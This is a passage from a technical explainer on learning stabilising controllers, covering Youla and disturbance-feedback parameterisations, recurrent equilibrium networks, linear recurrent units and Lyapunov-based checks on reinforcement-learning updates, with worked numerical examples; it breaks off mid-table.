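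In the running example, with a single coefficient q and a start from x = 1, the cost is

J(q) = 1 + (q − 0.7)² + 1.99 (q + 0.5)²

This is a parabola with its minimum at q ≈ −0.098. Further coefficients bring the cost down towards the LQR optimum:

| Coefficients in Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 1.9867 | 1.9579 | 1.9532 | 1.9524 | 1.9522 |

The learner also avoids the steep slope near the edge of the stable interval. With 0.25 as the base gain and a single q to adjust, the curvature is 24 everywhere, so the guaranteed step size is 0.042, compared with 0.00012 when adjusting k directly from 0.25. The best q then lowers the cost from 10.9 to 2.3. A longer Q on this base has a higher curvature, up to about 830, because corrections fade slowly when the state shrinks by only 5 per cent per step. With a base gain of 0.7, the limit is about 8. The base controller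 therefore affects how fast the learner improves, but not what it can reach. If the steps are too long, q and the cost can diverge, but every controller along the way still stabilises the plant.

An exact search would need infinitely many coefficients. Tedrake (2024) notes in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* that practitioners commonly cut off the impulse response after a fixed number of steps. This loses little accuracy when the coefficients decay quickly, as they do for k = 1. For k = 0.25 on the base gain of 0.7, the coefficients are 0.45 × 0.95ʲ, and the fiftieth is still about 8 per cent of the first. A learner can instead adjust a recursion, including its decay rate, which represents slow responses with few parameters. This generally makes the search non-convex, but it preserves stability as long as the decay rate stays below 1 in magnitude.

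Convexity also depends on leaving the controller's structure free. If the controller must have no memory, so that u = −k x, the Qs for k = 0.5 and k = 1 are both admissible, but their average contains two different decay rates and belongs to a controller with memory. The admissible Qs then form a curve, and searching over them is as awkward as searching over k.

The affine formula also shows limits that apply to every linear controller. In the example, w(t) always enters x(t+1) with a factor of 1, because the controller can respond to a disturbance only after it has happened. Megretski traces less obvious limits to unstable zeros, which are patterns of growing signals that T₁ or T₂ blocks. A zero of T₂ hides something from the measurements, while a zero of T₁ limits the controller even if it knows the state and the disturbances completely.

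### Predictive control and system-level synthesis

Model predictive control plans commands over a limited number of future steps, applies the first one, and then plans again. To prepare for disturbances, it can plan feedback rules instead of fixed commands. If these rules apply adjustable gains to current and past states, the gains multiply one another because each state already depends on earlier gains. In the example, starting from x = 1 with gains k₀ and k₁, the state after two steps is (1.2 − k₀)(1.2 − k₁). Disturbance feedback avoids these products by applying the gains to past disturbances instead. With the base gain of 0.7 and adjustable gains q₀ and q₁, the state after two steps is 0.25 + 0.5q₀ + q₁.

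Zheng (2020) explains in *Youla Parameterization and Disturbance Feedback Implementation* that when a plant has limits on its states and inputs, the disturbance gains that respect those limits for every allowed disturbance form a convex set, while the corresponding state gains generally don't. Both kinds of rule can produce exactly the same behaviour, so switching to disturbance feedback loses nothing. If disturbances in the running example never exceed 0.1 in size, the law with a single q keeps the state within 0.1 × (1 + 2|0.5 + q|). A limit of 0.15 on the state then allows every q from −0.75 to −0.25.

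A plan over finitely many steps can omit the base controller, since even an unstable plant's state stays finite in that time. But the base controller is essential when the system runs indefinitely, because with u(t) = q w(t−1) alone, the example's state keeps growing by 20 per cent per step for every q except −1.2.

System-level synthesis makes the closed-loop responses themselves the design variables. In the example these are two sequences, the state's response a₀, a₁, … to a unit disturbance and the command's response b₀, b₁, …. They must satisfy

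a₀ = 1 and aⱼ₊₁ = 1.2 aⱼ + bⱼ

and both must decay. The link to Q is simple, since qⱼ = bⱼ + 0.7 aⱼ. A related method, which *An Input-Output Parametrization of Stabilizing Controllers* (2019) introduces, works with the responses between inputs and outputs. Neither formulation requires a stabilising controller beforehand, but both come with equations that the responses must satisfy exactly, and a plain gradient step would break them. Q has no such equations to satisfy, which suits a learner that changes its parameters freely.

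*On the Equivalence of Youla, System-level and Input-output Parameterizations* (2019) gives explicit affine maps between all three forms, so a design problem that is convex in one is convex in the others. In decentralised control, for instance, an exact convex version exists in any of the three forms only if the restrictions on what each input may respond to meet a condition called quadratic invariance.

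### From the 1970s to reinforcement learning

Youla, Bongiorno and Jabr discovered the parameterisation in the 1970s, and so, independently, did Kučera, as *Youla-Kučera Parameterization* recounts. Their version used transfer functions, which describe a linear system by how it responds to exponential signals, and wrote an unstable plant as a ratio of two stable systems. For the example, with z standing for a shift of one step forward in time, the ratio is

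1/(z − 1.2) = [1/(z − 0.5)] / [(z − 1.2)/(z − 0.5)]

The 0.5 is the closed-loop multiplier under the base gain of 0.7. In the observer version, the gains K and L provide this factorisation. Barbara and colleagues list several later names for similar ideas, including internal model control and, in online learning, "nature's y". Wang and colleagues credit the Youla form with the tightest known regret bounds for learning linear controllers online, where regret is the extra cost compared with the best controller in hindsight.

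Reinforcement learning researchers had little contact with this work until 2011, when *Feedback controller parameterizations for reinforcement learning* (Roberts, Manchester and Tedrake) examined how much the choice of parameterisation affects learning. The paper focuses on weakly stable systems, where an unsuitable parameterisation easily leads to unstable controllers. It compares four linear parameterisations, including Youla's, with REINFORCE, a model-free policy gradient method, as the learning algorithm. The task is reaching with a linearised model of a flexible manipulator, an arm that bends and vibrates as it moves.

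Some of the natural but naive parameterisations performed very poorly, while the Youla form had several advantages in robustness and performance. The running example suggests why. Near the edge of the stable interval, a small random change to k can make a run diverge or multiply its cost, so the estimated slope is erratic. A random change to q is less likely to do either, because the closed loop stays stable and the curvature is the same everywhere. The comparison covers a single task whose linearised plant satisfies the theorem's main assumption, so it is weak evidence about an arm whose dynamics are nonlinear or poorly known.

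Later work has kept the architecture but replaced some of its parts. Wang and colleagues use a neural network for Q. In *Stabilizing reinforcement learning control*, Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2023) use deep reinforcement learning to search over the Youla–Kučera form. They build the internal model from recorded data instead of deriving it from equations.

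## How does this work for nonlinear systems and neural networks?

Most of the Youla construction carries over to nonlinear plants. A learner can still keep a stabilising controller fixed and adjust a stable system that reacts to disturbances, and the closed loop stays stable for every setting of that system. But the search is no longer convex, and the stability guarantee is weaker if the sensors don't measure the full state. A neural network can serve as the adjustable system if its internal memory can't diverge, which requires a special construction.

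### Feeding back disturbances

Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), and the controller measures the whole state and knows f exactly. After every step it can work out the disturbance that has just acted:

w(t−1) = x(t) − f(x(t−1), u(t−1))

The starting state again counts as the first disturbance. Let u = M(w), where M is any rule that computes the command u from the disturbances w so far. In *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) prove that if the plant is already stable, any stable M gives a stable closed loop, and every policy that keeps the plant stable can be written as u = M(w) for some stable M.

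Stability here means ℓp-stability, where the designer chooses p. For p = 2, disturbances with a finite sum of squares must produce states and commands with finite sums of squares. For p = ∞, bounded disturbances must produce bounded states and commands.

The first statement holds for the same reason as in the linear case. Because the model is exact, the reconstructed disturbances equal the real ones whatever the controller does, so M and the plant are stable systems connected in series, with no feedback loop.

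Conversely, any policy that keeps the plant stable can be reproduced by a stable M. Given the disturbances, the plant and the policy determine the whole run, so the command at each step is a function of the disturbances up to that step. We choose this function as M. It is stable because the policy's closed loop is stable by assumption. M gives the same command as the policy at the first step, so the next state is the same, which makes the next command the same, and so on for the rest of the run.

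For example, take the stable plant

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t)

and compare the disturbance feedback u(t) = −3w(t−1) with the direct feedback u(t) = −3x(t). Starting from x = 1 without further disturbance, the states are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −3w | 1 | −2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| u = −3x | 1 | −2.5 | 8.75 | −21.9 | 76.6 |

Both overreact at the first step, but only the direct feedback keeps reacting to the resulting state. Conversely, the policy u = −0.5|x| cancels the plant's own motion, so each state equals the latest disturbance and the corresponding M is −0.5|w(t−1)|.

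In the linear case, mixing two Qs also mixes their responses, but this can fail in a nonlinear system. In this plant, u = −3w and u = 2w both lead to a state of 1.25 two steps after a unit disturbance first shows, but their average, u = −0.5w, leads to 0. The cost can therefore have suboptimal local minima even if it is convex in the states and commands. Furieri and colleagues don't expect gradient descent to find the best policy from every starting point, and claim only that the closed loop is stable wherever the descent stops.

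### Plants that need a base controller

Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Neural System Level Synthesis*, cover plants that are unstable by themselves. The command is then

u = K′(x) + M(w)

where K′ is a base controller that makes the plant respond stably both to disturbances and to additional commands. For instance, x(t+1) = 1.2|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t) grows by 20 per cent per step without control, and the base controller −0.7|x| turns it into the stable plant above. As with Q in the linear case, the learner doesn't have to satisfy the equations of system-level synthesis, which are nonlinear here.

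Every stable M gives a stable closed loop here too. The converse, that every stabilising controller comes from some stable M, also requires K′ to be stable when run by itself. Any fixed linear gain meets this condition, but a controller that adds up past errors does not. In the running example, a base command of −0.7x minus a tenth of the sum of all states so far stabilises the plant. To reproduce the plain law u = −0.7x, M would have to cancel the sum. After a unit disturbance the states add up to 2, so M's output would have to settle at 0.2, and under a steady disturbance it would have to grow without limit. No stable M does this, so the search cannot find the plain law even though that law also stabilises the plant.

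Recent work keeps this architecture and adds constraints. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) applies the theorem to stable and pre-stabilised plants. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) adds a projection that keeps the learned part of the command within a permitted range.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A standard feedforward network has no memory, so as long as its output grows at most in proportion to its input, it is a stable M. Useful corrections often depend on older disturbances, though, and that requires a recurrent network, whose internal state feeds back into itself. Standard recurrent networks can diverge for some weights. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) of Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, avoids this for every setting of its parameters. With ỹ as the input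 and ũ as the correction, its equations are

ξ(t+1) = A ξ(t) + B₁ n(t) + B₂ ỹ(t) + b₁

n(t) = σ(C₁ ξ(t) + D₁₁ n(t) + D₁₂ ỹ(t) + b₂)

ũ(t) = C₂ ξ(t) + D₂₁ n(t) + D₂₂ ỹ(t) + b₃

Here ξ is the network's memory, n lists the outputs of its neurons, and σ is an activation function with a slope between 0 and 1, such as ReLU or tanh. n appears on both sides of the second equation because neurons may take each other's outputs as inputs, and its value is the equilibrium that satisfies the equation. A deep network is a special case in which D₁₁ passes each layer's output to the next.

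A REN with one internal state and one neuron is enough to explain why it can't diverge. Leaving out the inputs, it is

ξ(t+1) = a ξ(t) + b n(t), n(t) = σ(c ξ(t))

If ξ changes by a small amount, the next ξ changes by between a and a + bc times that amount, depending on the slope of σ. The network contracts if both multipliers lie strictly between −1 and 1. A gradient step on a, b and c could break this condition, so Revay and colleagues let the learner adjust other parameters and compute a, b and c from them.

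In the small network, the learner adjusts three vectors, v₁, v₂ and v₃, which are the columns of a free matrix X. Their dot products form the matrix H = XᵀX + εI, where ε is a small positive constant. The weights are

a = 2H₃₁ / (H₁₁ + H₃₃), b = 2H₃₂ / (H₁₁ + H₃₃), c = −2H₂₁ / H₂₂

The dot product of two vectors is never larger than half the sum of their squared lengths, and ε makes the denominator slightly larger, so a lies strictly between −1 and 1. The same holds for a + bc because, apart from ε, it equals the value a would take if v₁ were reflected in the plane perpendicular to v₂, and reflection doesn't change a vector's length.

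For v₁ = (3, 1, 0), v₂ = (0, 2, 1) and v₃ = (3, −1, 0), the formulas give a = 0.8 and a + bc = 0.96, so the network contracts slowly. Changing the first entry of v₁ to −3 makes v₁ and v₃ point in exactly opposite directions. With ε = 0.01, a is then about −0.999, and the network contracts only because of ε.

Larger RENs use the same idea with blocks of H in place of single numbers. A general contraction condition requires a matrix built from the weights to be positive definite. H = XᵀX + εI is positive definite for every X, so the construction sets the matrix equal to H and computes the weights from its blocks. The input and output weights and the biases don't affect contraction, so the learner can choose them freely. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) contrasts this direct parameterisation with the earlier convex one, in which the learner adjusts the weights subject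 to matrix inequalities. Those inequalities are hard to check for large networks, whereas a direct parameterisation works with ordinary gradient descent.

Every REN built this way has a finite Lipschitz bound, and modifying H can enforce a bound chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues prove that, for bounded inputs, a large enough REN can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz system as closely as desired.

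### What a REN costs to run

A general REN takes a lot of computation because it must find the equilibrium of its neurons at every time step. Revay and colleagues do this with an iterative solver, and training also requires solving a linear system to obtain the gradients. They offer a variant that takes less computation, the acyclic REN, in which each neuron receives signals only from neurons earlier in a fixed order. A program can then compute the neurons one after another without iterating, and in their experience this variant often performs about as well.

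The RENs trained on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet had 75 internal states and 150 neurons. At that size, one time step of an acyclic REN takes about 40,000 multiplications, not counting inputs and outputs. If a general REN needed twenty rounds of its solver, it would take about twelve times as many. Computing H from X takes about 27 million multiplications, but this happens only once per parameter update, and a single pass through one 1,024-step training sequence already takes about 40 million. After training, the weights are fixed, so H no longer needs to be recomputed.

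Barbara and colleagues note that the equilibrium layer can be slow in large models, and that the construction does not combine easily with sparse structures such as convolutions, which image-processing networks rely on. X is also large, accounting for 90,000 of the roughly 118,000 parameters in the F-16 models.

### Linear recurrent units

A linear recurrent unit makes the memory linear and leaves the nonlinearity to a network at the output. The memory is a set of separate modes, each with its own multiplier:

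qⱼ(t+1) = λⱼ qⱼ(t) + input

The multiplier λⱼ is complex, so the mode can oscillate as well as decay. The mode is stable if the magnitude of λⱼ is below 1. One way to ensure this is to set the magnitude to exp(−e^μ) and the angle to φ, where μ and φ are free parameters. The magnitude is 0.37 for μ = 0 and 0.95 for μ = −3, and it stays below 1 for every real μ. An output network without memory then combines the modes into a correction. Since its output is not fed back into the modes, it can't make them diverge.

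*Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (Furieri, 2026) adapts this unit, which Orvieto and colleagues introduced in 2023, to continuous time. A continuous-time mode is stable if λ has a negative real part, so Furieri sets the real part to a small negative constant minus a positive function of a free parameter. He also scales each mode's input by the mode's decay rate. Without this scaling, a mode that decays a hundred times more slowly than another would respond a hundred times more strongly to the same constant input.

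Updating 75 modes takes 75 complex multiplications per step, or about 300 ordinary ones, compared with 5,625 for a full 75-by-75 matrix. There is no equilibrium to solve for and no large matrix to factor. The total computation depends mainly on the output network, which can be as small or large as the task requires. Furieri's policies had about 7,300 parameters in total. However, one layer of modes has only linear memory, so effects such as remembering large disturbances for longer have to come from the output network. A REN can build such effects into the memory itself.

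### When sensors miss part of the state

If the controller measures only part of the state, it can't compute w exactly. As in the linear case, it then needs an observer, and Q reacts to the innovations ỹ. Barbara and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The plant under the base controller is contracting, and its response to known inputs, disturbances and added commands has a Lipschitz bound.
- The observer is contracting, and its estimate has a Lipschitz bound with respect to commands, measurements and other known inputs.
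- With no disturbance or noise and a correct starting estimate, the observer reproduces the plant's motion exactly.
- The equations are piecewise differentiable, and the output maps have Lipschitz bounds.

The plant need not be stable on its own. In the running example, the plant's state grows by 20 per cent at each step when left alone, but an observer with gain L = 0.7 still halves the estimation error at each step.

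If finite-gain stability is enough, the first assumption need only require a finite gain under the base controller. Every finite-gain stable Q then gives a finite-gain stable closed loop. If the base controller also has a finite gain, every controller that gives a finite-gain stable closed loop corresponds to some finite-gain stable Q.

Finding a suitable pair of base controller and observer is often the hard part. A plant that is already contracting needs no base controller, and a copy of its model can serve as the observer. For linear plants, the gains K and L do the job. Other plants may have a structure that helps. Barbara and colleagues use this three-state plant, which measures x₂ and x₃:

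ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₃

ẋ₂ = x₁² − x₂ − 2x₁x₃ + x₃

ẋ₃ = −x₂ + u

The dots denote time derivatives, and the equations leave out disturbances. The base controller u = x₂ − 1.5x₃ cancels x₂ in the last equation and leaves ẋ₃ = −1.5x₃. So x₃ decays first, then x₁, which depends only on x₃, and finally x₂. Similarly, the observer's correction makes the error in x₃ decay independently of the others, which then decay too.

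Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) offer a more general route in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*. They give conditions under which an engineer can design a state feedback and an observer separately for a nonlinear plant, which is standard for linear plants but does not work for nonlinear ones in general. The plant must contract when the feedback receives the true state, the observer must contract and match the plant, and both the feedback and the plant's response to commands need Lipschitz bounds. The closed loop that combines the feedback and observer then converges exponentially to the same equilibrium from every starting state.

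The paper also bounds the effect of a wrong initial state estimate. If the feedback loop contracts at rate 1 and the observer at rate 2, an initial estimation error of 1 pushes the state off course by at most a quarter of the product of the two Lipschitz bounds, and the effect then fades. For plants modelled by recurrent neural networks, the paper gives matrix inequalities that a program can solve to compute the feedback controller and the observer.

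However, the combined closed loop is not necessarily contracting, so such a pair does not automatically satisfy the first of Barbara and colleagues' assumptions. It should satisfy the finite-gain version, since the same kind of argument shows that disturbances and added commands have a limited effect.

### How contraction can be lost

With these four assumptions, one might expect a contracting Q to give a contracting closed loop. Barbara and colleagues found a simple plant for which it doesn't:

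x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + (u(t) − η(t)) + w(t), y(t) = x(t)

Here η is a known reference signal. The plant contracts by itself, so the base controller is zero. The observer is a copy of the model without the disturbance, x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + (u(t) − η(t)), and ỹ = x − x̂. Q has no memory and reacts only when the plant is well above its estimate:

u = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0)

Set η to zero, apply a constant disturbance of 2, and compare two runs. Run A starts from x = −1 and x̂ = 0, and run B from x = 0 and x̂ = −1. The plant's states are:

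| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | −1 | 2.50 | −6.75 | −8.38 | 6.19 | −1.47 | −9.30 | 6.41 | −0.93 | −9.35 |
| Run B | 0 | −0.50 | −2.75 | −0.38 | −2.19 | −0.97 | −1.73 | −1.27 | −1.54 | −1.39 |

Runs A and B have the same controller and disturbance and differ only in where they start. Run B settles at about −1.44, while run A ends up in a cycle through 6.31, −0.92 and −9.33. Without the disturbance, both runs converge to zero.

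The cause is a hidden loop. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

ỹ(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| − 0.5|x̂(t)| + w(t)

In a linear plant, the first two terms would reduce to a multiple of ỹ. Here they also depend on x̂. If x and x̂ are both positive, the terms equal 0.5ỹ, and if both are negative, they equal −0.5ỹ. The command changes x̂, x̂ affects the innovations, and the innovations determine the next command. Contraction is safe if the command does not affect the innovations, as in linear plants, plants with fully measured states, and plants without uncertainty.

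This plant measures its whole state, but the observer does not use the measurement. If the observer is instead x̂(t+1) = 0.5|y(t)| + (u(t) − η(t)), the innovation is always the latest disturbance, and the loop disappears. The command is then −7.5 from the second step onwards, and every run settles at about −3.67. The choice of observer therefore matters even when the observer satisfies all the assumptions.

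If better measurements are not available, the designer can limit how strongly Q reacts. In the example, a change in the command changes x and x̂ by at most twice as much each, and therefore ỹ by at most four times as much. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the gains around a loop multiply to less than 1, so a Lipschitz bound below 1/4 on Q restores contraction. The Q in the example has a bound of 5. The factor of four is a crude estimate, so somewhat larger bounds than 1/4 may also work.

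### The weaker property that remains

Even in the counterexample the state stays bounded. Since |x| and |x̂| never differ by more than x and x̂ do, the innovation satisfies

|ỹ(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|ỹ(t)| + |w(t)|

whatever the command. With a disturbance of 2, ỹ eventually stays within 4 of zero (or arbitrarily close to that limit), so the command can't fall below about −17.5, and the state ends up between about −15.5 and 9.75 from any start. For disturbances smaller than 0.25, ỹ eventually stays below 0.5, where Q does nothing, and the runs converge again.

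Barbara and colleagues prove a general version under their four assumptions and mild additional smoothness conditions. They call the property d-tube contraction, where d stands for the disturbances and measurement noise together. For two runs with the same inputs, it says that

|χ(t) − χ′(t)| ≤ κ αᵗ + γ · max|d|

where χ collects the states of the plant, the base controller and Q together with the estimation error. The constant κ depends on how the two runs start, α is below 1, and γ is fixed. The first term fades, leaving the runs within a tube whose width is proportional to the largest disturbance. A companion bound limits how much the closed loop's response changes when known inputs such as η change. The combined property is stronger than finite-gain stability and weaker than contraction.

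The difference matters less for a plant that only has to stay near a setpoint under small disturbances, where a narrow tube is probably enough. It matters more for testing, because a run from one starting state may be a poor guide to a run from another, even with identical disturbances. Barbara and colleagues recommend estimating disturbances as accurately as possible and passing the estimates to the controller as known inputs, which leaves less of the disturbance in d.

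If the only error is in the initial estimate and there are no disturbances, the tube shrinks to zero and the runs converge exponentially. They may first move apart by an amount that depends on the initial estimation errors.

Conversely, suppose the observer consists of the plant's model plus a Lipschitz correction based on the innovation, and the base controller acts on the observer's estimate. Then, by much the same argument as for linear plants, every controller that gives a contracting and Lipschitz closed loop corresponds to some contracting and Lipschitz Q. So the search covers all controllers with this strong property, plus some, like the one in the counterexample, that have only the weaker one. With full state measurement, the search covers exactly the controllers that give contracting and Lipschitz closed loops.

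For observers of other forms, the converse holds only for controllers that would also stabilise the observer itself, with the innovations acting as its disturbance. The base controller must be contracting and Lipschitz. An observer that receives the full command and feeds a fixed Lipschitz feedback law meets this requirement, even if the resulting controller would diverge when run by itself.

### Starting from a linearisation

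All these results need a plant that is globally stable or a base controller that makes it so. For a complicated robot, neither may be available. Engineers usually do have a linear controller that works near one operating point, which they design on a linear approximation of the plant. Furieri shows that this is enough for a local guarantee. His result applies to continuous-time plants of the form

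ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

which includes most models of robot arms, vehicles and other mechanical systems. It also assumes that the controller measures the whole state and knows f and g.

Stability here means local exponential stability, where the state decays at least as fast as some exponential from every start close enough to the equilibrium. By the theorem, a controller achieves this exactly when it is the sum of a linear feedback that stabilises the linearised plant and the output of learnable dynamics that are locally exponentially stable. Requiring the linearisation to be stable loses no generality, since a smooth nonlinear controller can stabilise a plant exponentially only if its linear part does too.

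One version of the controller runs a copy of the plant,

x̂̇ = f(x) + g(x)u + (x − x̂)

and gives the command u = Kx̂ + h(q, x̂, x), where q is the memory of the learned part. Since f(x) and g(x)u appear in both equations, the error e = x − x̂ obeys ė = −e and fades regardless of the command. The equations for q and h may use x and x̂, but only in ways that have no effect when the two are equal. Once e is gone, q therefore runs by itself and decays, and its contribution to the command decays with it. (A further factor, which can change the direction of this contribution but not enlarge it, leads to magnitude-and-direction policies.)

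The proof uses a separate Lyapunov function for each of x, e and q. The function for e falls by itself. Those for q and x can rise, but only by amounts proportional to the squares of the signals that drive them. A weighted sum of the three functions therefore falls everywhere near the equilibrium if the function for q has a large enough weight and the function for e has a still larger one. For the converse, q contains a copy of the plant together with the given controller, and h subtracts the linear feedback and adds the given controller's command.

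The theorem strengthens a 1997 result by Imura and Yoshikawa, which covered asymptotic stability. It excludes every controller that fails to stabilise the equilibrium exponentially, but it says nothing about how large the region of attraction is. Consider the plant ẋ = x³ + u with the policies

u = −x + c x³

For every c, the policy has the same linear part and stabilises the origin exponentially, so the search includes all of them. The closed loop is ẋ = −x + (1 + c)x³, and its region of attraction depends strongly on c:

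| c | −1 | 0 | 3 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region of attraction | all states | \|x\| < 1 | \|x\| < 0.5 | \|x\| < 0.1 |

If a learner starts each run at x = 0.4, its runs are stable for c = 3. If an update changes c to 6, the region of attraction shrinks to |x| < 0.38 and the next run diverges, although the new policy is still locally exponentially stabilising. The local theorem therefore rules out divergent runs during training only if every run starts close enough to the equilibrium for every policy the learner tries. Furieri suggests combining the parameterisation with Lyapunov, barrier or contraction certificates, which can estimate the region of attraction and help to enlarge it.

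## Can stability be enforced by checking or correcting each update?

The methods described so far build stability into the form of the controller. A learner can instead use an ordinary policy, such as a standard neural network, and test each update to it. If the updated policy fails, the learner can reject the update, replace the policy with the nearest one that passes, or add a penalty to the training objective. Most of these tests check whether one step of the closed loop lowers a Lyapunov function V.

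Such a test is easy on the one-state plant. The state shrinks by at least 10 per cent per step when |1.2 − k| is at most 0.9, so a learner that proposes k = 0.1 fails the test and can either keep its previous k or move to k = 0.3. The test is harder when the learner doesn't know the factor 1.2, when the policy is a neural network, or when nobody has a suitable V.

### A certified region that grows with data

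In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues combined an approximate model of a partly unknown plant with a Gaussian process that learns the model's errors. For every state and input, it gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ, which is small near earlier measurements. If the true next state lies within βσ of μ, the learner can compute the highest value V could have after one step. A set V(x) ≤ c passes the usual Lyapunov test for a region of attraction if V decreases even in this worst case.

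Suppose the plant with k = 0.7 has an unknown error of at most 0.6x². The size of the next state is then at most 0.5|x| + 0.6x², which is smaller than |x| only for |x| < 0.83. If measurements reduce the error bound to 0.1x², the certified region grows to |x| < 5.

To collect these measurements, the learner chooses the state and input with the greatest uncertainty, from states in the certified region and inputs that are sure to keep the next state there. From x = 0.5 with the wider error bound, the next state is 0.6 + u, give or take 0.15, so the learner can try any u between −1.28 and 0.08. The current policy then brings the plant back, and the learner updates the model, the policy and the region.

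With probability at least 1 − δ, every region certified during training lies inside the true region of attraction of the policy at that time. The theorem assumes that:

- the plant has no random disturbances, and both plant and policy have known Lipschitz bounds
- βσ covers the model error for all states, inputs and updates at once, with probability 1 − δ
- V is given
- the initial policy stabilises the plant near the equilibrium.

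A further theorem, on exploration, shows that an idealised version of the algorithm eventually certifies at least as much as a learner that already knows, to within a small error, how V changes inside the safe set. The theorem requires a known bound on the complexity of the model error, and the idealised algorithm must solve an optimisation problem that the paper calls intractable. The practical algorithm keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee.

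The experiment simulated a pendulum that a motor with limited torque had to hold upright. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the experiment set β to 2 because the theorem's value was too conservative for efficient learning. If errors are Gaussian, a β of 2 covers about 95 per cent of them at any single state, so the bound may well fail somewhere on a grid of thousands of states. The theorem's joint guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this run.

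The grid also limits the method to small systems. A computer can only check finitely many states, so V must fall by an extra margin at each of them to cover the states in between. For the one-state plant with k = 0.7 and states between −1 and 1, a grid of 1,000 points requires a margin of about 0.006. V falls by 0.75x², which exceeds this margin only for |x| above 0.09. Closer to zero, the theory relies on the initial policy. With 1,000 points per state variable, a pendulum needs a million points and a quadrotor with twelve state variables needs 10³⁶. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest adaptive grids for larger systems. They also note that the checks need not run in real time, since the plant can keep using the last certified policy.

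### Projecting onto matrix inequalities

For some plants, a single matrix condition can replace the grid. Consider the one-state plant with the policy

u = −k x − b tanh(x)

Since tanh(x) lies between 0 and x, each step multiplies the state by a number between 1.2 − k and 1.2 − k − b. The state shrinks by at least 10 per cent per step if k and k + b both lie between 0.3 and 2.1. If a gradient step ends at k = 0.5 and b = −0.5, small states grow by 20 per cent per step. The nearest pair that meets the condition is k = 0.65 and b = −0.35.

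Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, extend this to controllers based on RENs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Combine the plant's state and the controller's memory into one vector ζ, and use ζᵀPζ as the Lyapunov function.
2. Require this function to fall by a factor of at least ρ² per step for every neuron output between the known bounds. The result is a matrix inequality that involves P and the weights.
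3. Give the products of P and the weights names of their own, as Y = KP did for state feedback. This makes the condition a linear matrix inequality, whose solutions form a convex set.
4. After each gradient step in the new variables, find the nearest point in this set and compute the controller's weights from it.

Every controller used during training then makes the state of the model decay exponentially. The method requires an exact linear model but no base controller. It excludes some stabilising controllers because a single quadratic function has to prove stability for every behaviour the neurons' bounds allow.

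The paper also covers plants with nonlinear parts that stay between two lines, such as the difference between an angle and its sine in a pendulum. For these plants, the projection alternates between two convex problems. In simulation, a controller with four neurons earned slightly more reward on the pendulum than an earlier recurrent network with eight. But the guaranteed decay was slow. With ρ = 0.999 and steps of 0.02 seconds, the bound takes 14 seconds to halve, while training runs lasted at most 4 seconds.

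In another test, the projection used a neural-network model of the pendulum. The true pendulum still came to rest from all 49 starting states tried, although the guarantee covered only the model.

Junnarkar and colleagues give no computing times, but doubling the number of neurons multiplies the computation in a standard interior-point solver by about 64. For a plant with twelve states and a controller with 150 neurons, the matrix has 348 rows and the problem has more than 22,500 unknowns. Each solver iteration would need about 4 trillion multiplications, over 100,000 times as many as the direct parameterisation of the F-16 RENs needed per update, and the learner has to solve a new problem after every gradient step.

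### What sampled trials certify

Cao and colleagues project the network weights without using matrix inequalities. Their policy adds a neural network, which initially outputs zero, to a stabilising backup controller. The engineer must know a Lyapunov function V for the backup. The updated policy must retain a chosen fraction of the backup's decrease in V and stay within a given region.

The learner measures how recent weight changes affected these conditions at a set of test states. It combines these measurements with an estimate of the curvature, which is how quickly the effect of a weight change can change. On the one-state plant, let the condition be (1.2 − k)² ≤ 0.81. At k = 0.7 the left side is 0.25, and lowering k by d raises it by d + d². If the learner uses the correct slope but half the true curvature, it calculates that it can lower k to 0.244. The condition fails when the learner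 tests that gain, so it doubles the curvature estimate and gets k = 0.3, which passes.

The size of the projection problem depends on the number of stored weight changes and conditions, not on the size of the network, so the method is practical for networks far too large for matrix inequalities. However, it is conservative because the learner can only combine directions it has already tried.

The stability proof requires the conditions to hold at every state in the region, but the algorithm tests only a finite set. With a nonlinear policy, V could rise at an untested state between two tested ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues cover such gaps with Lipschitz bounds, but Cao and colleagues have no such margin and describe the test set as a substitute for exhaustive verification.

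The algorithm also evaluates the raw gradient update before projecting it. On hardware, this evaluation could run an unstable controller, so it should be done in a simulator.

In the control experiment, the policy learned to imitate a deliberately harmful expert on a double integrator, a mass moved by a limited force. The policy became more like the expert while keeping the estimated region from which the backup could bring the mass to rest. The expert alone lost much of that region. The plant has only two states, so a fairly dense set of tests is practical, but it would not be for a quadrotor.

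### Lyapunov penalties

A penalty lets the learner trade stability against reward. *LC-SAC* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) adds one to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free algorithm. The method first fits a model to data recorded while a conventional controller runs the plant. This model is linear in the state variables and some nonlinear functions of them, and solving a Riccati equation for it gives a quadratic V. During training, the learner predicts one step ahead and penalises increases in V over the worst quarter of each batch. The penalty's weight rises automatically while these increases exceed a tolerance.

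They compared LC-SAC with SAC on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. The figures are the mean and standard deviation of the best evaluation return:

| Task | SAC | LC-SAC | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, stabilisation | 105.8 ± 52 | 110.2 ± 44 | +4% |
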